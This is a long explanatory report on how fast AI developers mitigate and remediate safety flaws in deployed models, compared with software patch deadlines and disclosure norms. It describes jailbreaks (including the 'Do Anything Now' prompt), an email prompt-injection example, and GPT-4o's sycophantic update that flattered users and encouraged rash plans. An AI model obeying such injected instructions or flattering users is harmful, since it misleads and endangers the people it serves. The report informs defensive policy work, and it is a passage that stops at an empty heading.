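# How quickly developers fix safety flaws in deployed AI models

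## What a repair is, and when its clock starts and stops

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reach the public with flaws that their developers missed or could not remove before release. A safety flaw is a property of a deployed model, or of the system around it, that lets it cause harm its developer meant to prevent. Users, outside researchers or company staff find such flaws after release, and the developer then has to change a system people already rely on. How long this takes depends on which part of the system the developer changes. The reported time also depends, more than one might expect, on when people start and stop counting.

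### The layers of a deployed model

A chatbot consists of several parts, most of which the developer can change separately, though it looks like one program to its user.

The lowest layer is the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the software company Red Hat, describes the product of training as a file of billions of numbers and calls such models "mostly data with some code". The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions the developer places ahead of every conversation. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or answers and can block them. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, the request goes to a less capable model instead, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

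The serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that run the model and deliver its answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a service that runs on three families of chips and reaches customers through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so engineers have to check any change to this layer on every combination of chip and platform. The outermost layer is the product, with its user accounts, where the developer can ban a customer, cap the number of requests per hour or switch off a feature such as web browsing.

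### Four kinds of flaw

The best-known kind of safety flaw is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that refuses to explain how to make a bomb but answers once the user surrounds the same question with additional text. A jailbreak is universal if it works across a whole class of harmful requests, as the "Do Anything Now" prompt did in ChatGPT's early days.

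A model can also cause harm without an attacker. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and tended to encourage their grievances and rash plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists heightened anger and impulsive actions among the effects, and says such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health.

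Prompt injection hides hostile instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Specialists usually treat this as a security problem, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that it can result in safety harms, such as toxic output or the exposure of personal information. Instructions and reading material reach the model as one stream of text, and researchers quoted by Willison (2026) on his blog call the underlying mechanism "role confusion". They expect defence to remain "a perpetual whack-a-mole game" until models can reliably tell who is speaking.

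Finally, the serving infrastructure can fail while the model's weights stay the same. In August 2025, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. A separate fault that month occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. These bugs damaged quality more than safety, but they matter here because Anthropic dated them in unusual detail, and few developers have published anything as detailed about repairing a dangerous flaw.

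### No faulty line

The routing error had an ordinary software cause. Engineers found the logic that sent requests to the wrong servers and rewrote it. Such causes can be very hard to find. Another of the 2025 bugs came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. But there was a specific cause, and once the engineers found it, they could change it and leave the rest alone.

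No single entry in a model's weights tells it to flatter the user or refuse questions about bombs. Training adjusts the weights together until the model's answers score well, and each behaviour is spread across a great many of them. CNAS explains that the boundary between requests a model refuses and requests it answers is an approximation from training data. Better data makes the approximation more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly, so some requests will still be wrongly answered or refused.

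The OpenAI update that caused the flattery combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. This diagnosis explains how the training went wrong, but it doesn't identify any number in the model file that someone could correct.

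Targeted repairs also tend to change model behaviour they were not meant to change. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested four methods that alter a model's internal signals as it runs, to suppress one known jailbreak at a time. For each jailbreak, they generated 19 harmful variants, which the repaired model should refuse, and 10 harmless requests with similar wording or structure, which it should answer. Some methods that blocked the harmful variants well also made the model refuse many of the harmless requests, while its score on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed. The results suggest that a dangerous behaviour can be hard to separate from similar harmless ones. They provide little evidence about how well a large company can retrain its flagship model, because the main tests used small, freely downloadable models and the methods did not change the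 weights.

This is one reason developers try the other layers first. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) note that major new versions are costly and infrequent, so deployed models are left with known gaps between releases. As a stopgap, they propose adding a short learned prefix before the user's input to steer the old model towards the behaviour of a safer one. The prefix increased the parameter count of Meta's Llama 2 by 0.003%.

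### Seven dates

A flaw enters the running system, usually with a release or an update. Somebody discovers it, and the developer learns of it, perhaps much later. The developer mitigates the flaw by reducing the harm without removing the cause, and remediates it by removing the cause, as far as tests can show. The fix reaches every copy of the model. At some point, the public finds out about the flaw.

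Real cases skip some of these dates and blur others. The two repairs from 2025 with the best public records look like this:

| Date | Claude routing error | GPT-4o flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 5 August | 24–25 April |
| Discovered | Early August, in users' complaints | Hints from testers before launch; clear by 27 April |
| Known to the developer | Late August, when Anthropic began to investigate | 27 April |
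| Mitigated | No separate step | Night of 27 April, by a new system prompt |
| Remediated | 4 September | Rollback to the earlier version, begun 28 April |
| Fixed in every copy | 16 September; 18 September on Bedrock | About 29 April |
| Made public | 9 September (notice); 17 September (full account) | Within days; full account on 2 May |

How long did Anthropic take to fix the routing error? Counting from 29 August, when a routine change to the balancing of traffic made the fault much worse, to the deployment of the fix on 4 September gives six days. Counting from the fault's introduction to the deployment of the fix gives 30. From introduction to the last copy, on Bedrock, it is 44 days, and that is the exposure window in the strict sense: the time during which a flaw can do its damage somewhere in a running system. All three figures rest on the company's own dates. (The one for Bedrock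 fell a day after Anthropic published the account that contains it, so it was either a forecast or a later edit.)

Public notices can give yet another end date. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on the company's status page, marked the issue resolved on 9 September and listed its duration as 5 August to 4 September. By the postmortem's dates, the rollout had at least a week left when the issue was marked resolved. Both documents may be correct, since a developer can reasonably call a problem solved when the fix goes live on the main service, but a customer on Bedrock might not consider it solved until the fix arrives there.

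The date on which a developer learned of a flaw is also hard to determine. Users complained about Claude from early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could look at. At OpenAI, some expert testers thought before the launch that the new GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and the responses of users in a small trial were favourable. OpenAI's first mitigation came within hours if discovery means the Sunday when the problem became clear, but the clock starts before the launch if the testers' impressions count as discovery.

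### From days to harm

The number of days a fault lasts is a poor measure of the damage it does. At the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. On Vertex AI, where the fault lasted until 16 September, it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so the last stretch of the 44 days probably mattered very little. Three days of flattery from ChatGPT may have mattered more, since it then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair.

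A simple formula puts the dates and the damage together. Suppose that people put a flaw to harmful use *a* times a day. On day *t*₁ the developer applies a mitigation that stops a share *r* of those uses, and on day *t*₂ it remediates the flaw everywhere. Until *t*₁ every harmful use succeeds, which makes *a*·*t*₁ of them. Between the two dates only the share 1 − *r* gets through. The total is

*a*·*t*₁ + (1 − *r*)·*a*·(*t*₂ − *t*₁)

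Suppose a flaw allows 100 harmful uses a day, a mitigation on day 2 stops 95% of them, and remediation follows on day 60. There would be 200 harmful uses in the first two days and 5 a day over the remaining 58, or 290, for a total of 490. Without the mitigation, there would have been 6,000.

In this example, each day of delay before the mitigation adds 95 harmful uses, and each day of delay before the remediation adds 5. Bringing the mitigation forward by one day therefore prevents as many harmful uses as finishing the remediation 19 days sooner. If the mitigation stopped only half of the harmful uses, a day saved on either one would prevent 50, and the total would rise to 3,100.

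The total therefore depends heavily on *r*, which is hard to know. Anthropic's repair of the Fable 5 jailbreak, which researchers at Amazon had reported, was a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, not what determined people will try next. If attackers in the example found a way round the mitigation on day 10, and it stopped only 70% of attempts from then on, the total would be 1,740 instead of 490. The number of attempts can also change, particularly once a technique becomes public. The formula treats all harmful uses as equal, which is tolerable for spam but useless for a weapon, where even one success may be too many. It also has no term for false positives, the harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier would interrupt more routine coding work.

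The difference between mitigation and remediation explains at least part of a dispute over how quickly anyone can repair a jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper dispute Google's stated position that such issues need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Both positions can be true, because developers can often use a classifier to block a known technique, or even a family of techniques, quickly, while removing the underlying weakness may take years, if it is possible at all.

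### Prepared corrections

The idea that developers should prepare such measures in advance predates most of the machinery for them. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that testing before release will miss some dangers and that new uses will create others afterwards. Its remedy is borrowed from cybersecurity incident response teams. A developer could restrict particular users, limit how often people may call the model, remove capabilities or features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper says the developer should decide beforehand what would trigger each step and who has the authority to order it, and should agree on fallbacks with customers for whom an outage would be dangerous.

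O'Brien and colleagues separated containment, which limits the spread of an incident, from remediation, which addresses its root cause. Closing the account of someone who is using a model to design a pathogen is containment, and can be immediate. Remediation may require changing the model, then running experiments to confirm that the fix works and has caused no new problems. They state that their scheme covers only models whose access the developer controls. It does little for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

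They also worried that shutting a model down would get harder. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, but hardly anyone depended on either. In the clearest recent test, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for all users three days after its release, in June 2026, and restored access on 1 July. It did so because the US government had barred foreign nationals from the model after learning of the Amazon report, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. A model with paying customers can evidently still be shut down quickly, but this case doesn't show whether a company would do it unprompted.

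Some of what the 2023 paper asked for now exists. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for certain jailbreaks. Anthropic has drawn up a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In June 2026 it said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated software fixes since 1988.

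Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that how quickly developers respond to jailbreaks remains opaque to policymakers and the public, and they want an independent clearing house to publish the time-to-fix for each model. That figure would depend on the choice of dates as much as the count for the routing error does. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity", which excludes the time taken to confirm it.

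## How fixes are scheduled in conventional software

Software companies have decades of experience repairing products that people are already using. Their most urgent repairs are for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker do something the program's maker meant to prevent, such as reading another user's files or running commands on a company's server. The vendor, who maintains the program, writes a patch, an update that replaces the faulty part. The patch protects users only after they install it, so the time needed to fix a flaw includes both the time the vendor takes to release a patch after the flaw is reported and the time users take to install it.

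If a vendor takes 40 days to write a patch and a hospital takes another 60 to install it, the hospital is exposed for at least 100 days. Once the patch is released, attackers no longer have to find the flaw independently, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what was wrong. The days between release and installation can therefore be the riskiest, and the vendor has little control over them. A company that hosts its own chatbot has more control over this delay, since it installs most of its fixes itself.

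### Ninety days for the vendor

Someone who finds a vulnerability in another organisation's software usually cannot make that organisation fix it. Publishing the details immediately would put pressure on the vendor, but it would also help attackers. If the finder kept quiet indefinitely, a slow vendor could leave the flaw open for years. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and withholds the details for a period, called an embargo, to give the vendor time to fix it. When the embargo ends, the finder publishes the details, whether or not a patch exists.

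The best-known version of this rule comes from Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software. The standard notice in every report it sends, reproduced in Google Project Zero (2019), gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix, so the details of a flaw patched on day 20 appear on day 50, and those of a flaw patched on day 89 appear on day 119. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes that day, and users face a public flaw with no patch. For vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, the team allows seven days instead of 90.

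Project Zero used to publish a flaw's details once a patch was out, which left users little time to install it. For flaws reported from January 2020, according to Security Magazine, it waited the full 90 days even if the vendor finished early, so users had more time to install the patch. The team also decided that an incomplete fix would not earn a new deadline. It would add details of the remaining problem to the existing report, which might already be public. Google said at the time that, within 90 days, vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws the team reported. The team mostly studies the products of large companies, however, and volunteers who maintain a small project may not be able to match that rate.

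In 2021 Project Zero began allowing separate time for users to install patches. The Record (2021) reported that updating can take days or weeks in complex corporate networks, and quoted the team's Tim Willis, who described the new policy as 90 days to develop a patch and 30 to adopt it. Willis (2025) later announced a trial that kept those limits and added an early notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publicly names the vendor and product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. This can help companies that build another company's components into their own products, because they might otherwise not know a fix was coming. The trial also covers Big Sleep, an AI system that Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind to find vulnerabilities.

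### Shorter limits for flaws that AI finds

AI systems can now find vulnerabilities faster than people can fix them. Anthropic uses Claude to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. According to its dashboard, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. This suggests a large backlog, but some of the reports were probably recent, so 12% is not the share of maintainers who met a deadline.

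Anthropic has decided to shorten its disclosure deadlines. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 90 days for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. For later reports, the limit will be 30 days for critical or high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or the release of a patch if that comes sooner. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a flaw under attack, the target is seven days, as at Project Zero, with a possible seven-day extension. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and to publish when the deadline expires.

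Under the policy, Anthropic will also generally withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch appears, so that users can install it before attackers have instructions for exploiting the flaw. It may shorten this period if the details are already public, or lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to deploy.

A deadline for each flaw means little if the reports all arrive together. Suppose a volunteer can fix three vulnerabilities a month and receives 12 on the same day. The last fix will take about four months, so some fixes will miss even a 90-day deadline. If the same 12 reports arrive at three a month, the volunteer can meet a 30-day deadline for each one. Anthropic says it will pace its reports to what maintainers can handle, have a person confirm each finding, and include a proposed patch where it can. These promises may matter more to a small project than whether the deadline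 is 30 or 90 days.

The finder also has to keep to the schedule, because vendors have less reason to hurry if it regularly lets its deadlines pass. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's dashboard nearly three weeks after it launched. Ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline then in force, and 168 more would reach that deadline within 30 days. Anthropic's policy allows exceptions, and there may have been good reasons for waiting.

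### Scores and lists

Unlike vendors, users have to decide which patches to install first, and a large organisation may have thousands waiting. They have traditionally relied on severity ratings, which score how dangerous a flaw is. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the most common one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CVSS scores run from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 rated high and 9.0 or more rated critical.

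In version 3.1 of the standard, the basic score adds a measure of how easy the flaw is to exploit to a measure of the damage. Take a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network, without special conditions or any help from the victim, but only after logging in to an ordinary account. The standard assigns a number to each of these facts, and multiplying them gives

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

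If the attacker can then read everything, change everything and shut the system down, each of those three harms counts as 0.56, and the damage comes to

6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) ≈ 5.87

The sum is 8.71, which the standard rounds up to 8.8. If the attacker did not need an account, the 0.62 would become 0.85 and the score would rise to 9.8.

This calculation doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, or whether a particular organisation's copy of the software is connected to the internet. A flaw scored 8.8 is much more urgent on a public web server that criminals are attacking than on an isolated machine in a laboratory. The standard has optional adjustments for such circumstances, but people usually quote the basic score.

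In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of the US government's civilian networks, started a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited and ordered agencies to fix everything on it. Agencies had two weeks to fix newer flaws and six months to fix older ones (Tenable, *CISA BOD 26-04*, 2026). The rule was simple to follow, but a flaw that exposed a little information on an internal machine had the same deadline as one of the same age that gave an attacker control of a public server.

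### Four questions and sixteen combinations

On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced that system with CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, which is an order that federal civilian agencies must obey. National security systems are exempt. The new deadlines depend on four questions, each with two possible answers. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide for those who have to apply the directive, defines them as follows:

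- **Listed:** is the vulnerability in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws?
- **Exposed:** can people without authorisation reach the affected machine over a public network?
- **Automatable:** can attackers reliably automate the whole sequence of finding a target, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw?
- **Total:** does the exploit give complete control over the software, or disclose all the information on the system? If not, the impact is partial.

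The first, third and fourth questions are about the vulnerability, so CISA can answer them for everyone. Each agency has to work out for itself which of its machines are exposed. Together the answers give 16 combinations:

| | Not automatable, partial | Not automatable, total | Automatable, partial | Automatable, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
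| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the agency can wait until it next rebuilds the machine or gives it a scheduled major upgrade. The forensic check is a search for signs that an attacker has already got in, since a patch does not remove an intruder who got in before it was installed.

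Accounts of these tiers differ. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* describes the deadline as depending on how many of the four criteria a flaw meets. That is nearly right, since any three put a flaw in the three-day tier, but the deadline can also depend on which criteria it meets. A flaw that meets only one gets 14 days if it is listed, 60 if it is exposed or automatable, and no fixed date if it gives an attacker total control. Tenable puts every listed flaw that gives total control in the three-day tier with a forensic check, whereas CERT/CC's table allows 14 days when the machine is not exposed and the attack is not automatable. The table in Netzer (2026), *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, matches CERT/CC's in all 16 rows.

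A vulnerability from the summer of 2026 shows how the deadline can change. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported that CISA had listed CVE-2026-45659, a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server with a CVSS score of 8.8, and set a three-day deadline. The flaw lets an attacker run programs on the server remotely. Suppose that this gives the attacker total control, that attackers cannot reliably automate the exploit, and that an agency's server is open to the internet.

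The server is exposed and the flaw is total. Until CISA lists the flaw, the agency has 14 days to fix it. After the listing, the agency has three days and must carry out the forensic check. If it then disconnects the server from the internet, the deadline returns to 14 days, which is the limit for a listed, total, non-automatable flaw on an unexposed machine. If attackers could automate the exploit, disconnecting the server would not extend the deadline. The CVSS score is 8.8 in all of these cases.

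Disconnecting the server is a mitigation in the sense used for AI models, and agencies that do it get more time for the remediation under the directive. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the deadlines are meant to change with the facts in this way. It also reports that, in the most urgent cases, CISA recommends that the agency determine within two hours of a listing whether it needs a forensic check. The agency should save the contents of the machines' memory before patching, because turning a computer off destroys that evidence, and apply the critical patches within 24 hours. A report on whether anyone broke in should follow by hour 72.

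CISA expects to make room for these urgent fixes by letting most flaws wait. CyberScoop reports that at one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency is weak evidence for the whole government. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive, to start meeting the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, chose the same date for its matching rules.

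The schedule also depends on someone answering the questions. The directive says CISA publishes its three answers for every catalogued vulnerability, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the coverage at 45.8%, which would leave agencies to assess more than half of all vulnerabilities themselves. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings that fill the gap, so it has a financial interest in the comparison.

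### What organisations manage

Few organisations come close to these deadlines. The usual evidence is Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, whose 2026 edition covers more than 13,000 organisations. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. Both CyberScoop and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) quote the sentence that gives the other headline figure: the median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days, up from 32. CISA's own officials cited both numbers when they explained the new directive. (CIS's *Security Stagflation* calls the 43 days a mean, but Verizon's wording is "median".)

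The 26% and the 43 days are hard to combine. If organisations fixed only 26% of listed vulnerabilities, the median vulnerability was still open and had no repair time. The 43 days must therefore leave out at least some unfinished repairs, or count them on a different basis from the 26%, so the figure does not show that half of all exploited flaws are fixed within six weeks. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* describes the same problem with average repair times in general, which usually exclude whatever is still open and so make organisations look better if they close the easy cases and neglect the hard ones.

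Tenable prefers the half-life, the time until half of the affected machines have a fix. It reports 36 days for Microsoft Windows systems, many of which update automatically, and 369 days for network appliances, the devices that direct and filter traffic. If the same share of the remaining unpatched machines is fixed each day, about 94% of Windows machines would still be unpatched after three days and 76% after 14. About 97% of network appliances would still be unpatched after 14 days. These appliances are often at the edge of a network, where attackers can reach them.

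A heavier workload is a more likely reason for the worsening figures than the rise of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Help Net Security points out that Verizon's data predate that rise, and CIS, a non-profit that publishes security standards, says the median organisation in Verizon's report had roughly 50% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with than the year before. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says the patching figures show defenders "running harder than ever, and still falling behind". Those figures draw on more than a billion repair records from the security company Qualys.

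Project Zero and Anthropic both allow users 30 days to install a patch before the full details come out. If the median repair takes 43 days, even excluding unfinished repairs, many organisations will still be running the flawed version when that period ends.

### Faster attackers and the embargo

CISA's directive warns that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and its exploitation. A skilled person used to need days or weeks to work out the original flaw from a patch and write a program to exploit it. If a model can do much of that work in hours, users have to install patches sooner, and even 14 days may be too long for an exposed server.

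AI also weakens the case for a long embargo before the patch. An embargo protects users only while nobody hostile finds the same flaw. Suppose the chance of this happening is *p* on any given day. Over an embargo of *T* days, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

If *p* is 0.1%, a 90-day embargo carries a risk of about 9%, which many vendors would accept. If AI tools raise *p* to 1%, the risk is about 60% over 90 days and 26% over 30 days. At the higher rate, the vendor's users are more likely than not to face an attacker who knows about the flaw within 90 days, while the embargo keeps defenders from learning about it. If rediscovery has become this easy, 90 days of silence no longer protects users much.

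These values of *p* are illustrative, and the true rate surely varies a great deal between a shallow bug in a popular program and a subtle one in an obscure library. A good reply to the argument is that publishing a flaw before a patch exists turns a possible attacker into an almost certain one, so a shorter embargo helps only if it makes the vendor finish sooner. A large company can move engineers to the problem, but a volunteer with a queue of reports may not be able to speed up. CIS says that excess reports have already forced the data-transfer tool cURL and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty to shut their reward programmes. Users also need time to install a patch after its release, which is Anthropic's stated reason for continuing to hold back technical details.

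The disagreement is mainly about how often attackers independently find flaws under embargo and how much faster vendors work when they have less time. Project Zero's 97.7% figure suggests that well-staffed vendors respond to deadlines. The 12% figure on Anthropic's dashboard suggests that many open-source projects are limited by capacity, though it also reflects how recently the reports arrived.

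Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the Union to tell the authorities when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products, even if they have no patch yet. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

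Article 14 sets these deadlines for reporting but does not give a number of days for the patch. They start only when the manufacturer knows of active exploitation, so a flaw that a researcher reports privately, and that nobody seems to be exploiting, can remain under an ordinary embargo. But if a flaw is under attack, the vendor can no longer decide alone who knows about it in the first few days.

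### What makes a deadline workable

All these schedules rely on assumptions that software engineers rarely need to state. The most basic is that the vendor can reproduce the bug. Project Zero sends a detailed technical description with each report, and Anthropic has a human researcher confirm what Claude has found. An engineer with a good report can follow the same steps, see the same failure and start looking for the cause the same day. If the report is inadequate, the vendor could use much of a 30-day limit establishing whether there is a problem.

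The vendor must also check that the patch works. Engineers repeat the steps that caused the failure to confirm that it no longer occurs, then run the program's other tests to look for regressions, which are things that worked before the change and fail after it. Incomplete fixes sometimes get through these checks, which is why Project Zero has a rule about them. But the vendor and whoever reported the flaw can usually agree on what a complete fix would be, and so on whether the vendor has met the deadline.

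Users also need numbered versions. A public identifier such as CVE-2026-45659 gives everyone the same name for a flaw, and the vendor's notice lists the versions that contain it. An agency can then scan its machines and count those still running an old version. Without these identifiers and version numbers, CISA could not tell whether agencies were meeting a three-day deadline, and Qualys could not have compiled a billion records of repairs.

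The software that runs AI models can fit this system, since it has ordinary bugs and version numbers, but the models themselves fit it badly. A jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so a successful test of a fix shows only that the attack is less likely to work. Developers have begun to devise severity ratings for jailbreaks, but the existing definitions for software are an awkward starting point. CERT/CC, for example, classes an exploit as partial if it offers only a low random chance of total control. That may be reasonable for a server that crashes after a failed attack, but a chatbot's attacker can keep asking. An attacker who gets past the safeguards once in 50 attempts would expect to succeed about 20 times in a thousand.

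## How reports of flaws reach developers

A developer cannot start a repair until a usable report reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Until then, attackers can exploit the flaw. Thousands of organisations run programmes for reporting software vulnerabilities, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers who look for flaws in AI models did not know which reporting routes existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic.

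### Who accepts jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, as of August 2026, those two companies were the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. The table shows the routes they describe.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The company must accept the reporter, who signs a non-disclosure agreement |
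| Anthropic | Bounty programme for the same harms; unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Bounty as at OpenAI; the cyber programme is open to anyone, without an agreement |
| Google | Feedback button and legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address for model issues | Outside the company's bounty programme |
| Meta | None described | Jailbreaks excluded from its disclosure programme |

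Google, SpaceXAI and Meta do run programmes for conventional security problems, such as a fault that exposes other users' accounts. A person who finds a faulty login page therefore has a more formal way to report it than someone who gets weapons instructions out of a model. It can be hard to tell which flaws count as security problems. Longpre and colleagues report that Google defines four categories of attack through prompts and accepts three of them in its security programme.

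Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the ways to report a flaw from inside Google's product. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as unlawful in their country. Neither option lets them describe the method that produced the answer, and users who give a thumbs-down get no acknowledgement.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached redacted screenshots of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. This is a single case, reported by Barton-Cooper himself, and someone at xAI may have read his email and fixed the flaw. But a reporter who hears nothing cannot tell whether to wait, try again or warn someone else. Contacts at a developer can help a reporter get heard, but in Gleave's experience, developers who listen to his organisation still dispute how severe a finding is and decide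 alone when to update their safeguards.

### Secrecy without an end date

Anthropic's bounty terms, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without express consent. OpenAI's agreement makes all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. Unlike the 90-day embargo used by Google's Project Zero, these terms have no end date, so the developers face no outside deadline. We don't know whether they fix flaws more slowly as a result.

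In a survey by Longpre and colleagues, nine of the 12 reporting systems examined allowed public disclosure, including one each at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But those three companies' forms are for security vulnerabilities and follow the customs of the software industry.

Developers have said little about why they treat jailbreaks differently. Google says it excludes them because fixes take long-term work, a claim that is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that the non-disclosure agreements respond to a serious risk, since a jailbreak that leaks before it is fixed gives attackers a working method. The same risk might justify keeping full prompts secret even after the fix, because attackers could look for variants, but it is a poor reason to conceal that a resolved flaw existed.

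Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies are also protecting their reputations and worrying about lawsuits. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of known risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They report no developer giving this as its reason, and the fear could also lead a company to act on a detailed warning, since ignoring it might look worse in court. They propose a narrower agreement that would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw.

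Some people who find jailbreaks never submit a report. Testing a model for harmful answers can breach the developer's usage policies, and legal protections for security research may not cover it. Anonymity would help, but only three of the 12 systems in the survey offered it. Many jailbreakers publish their findings on X instead, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The developer then learns of the flaw at the same time as everyone else.

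### When one flaw affects several developers

The same jailbreak can work on models from different companies, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so the finder has to contact each company separately. They counted at least 30 required fields across the four forms needed to report one vulnerability to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security programme and CERT/CC.

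Barton-Cooper and Gleave say a non-disclosure agreement leaves it unclear whether participants in the bounty programmes may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for members to share such information, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave had to ask for figures on how much members use the arrangement.

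In conventional software, CERT/CC can act as a go-between that receives a report, contacts the affected vendors, helps to arrange an embargo and publishes an advisory once fixes are available. The length of the embargo is hard to set when vendors work at different speeds. Suppose four developers learn of a jailbreak on the same day, three block it within a week and the fourth needs 60 days. Publishing after a week would help attackers exploit the fourth developer's model, while waiting for the fourth would leave the public uninformed for another 53 days. A fixed time limit does not remove this conflict, but it lets everyone know in advance when the flaw will be published.

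There is no common limit on how long people must wait before publishing a jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programmes need the company's consent to publish, and those who report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 must coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic. People outside any programme decide for themselves whether and when to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that would tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, then allow a limited time for repairs.

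### One report for many recipients

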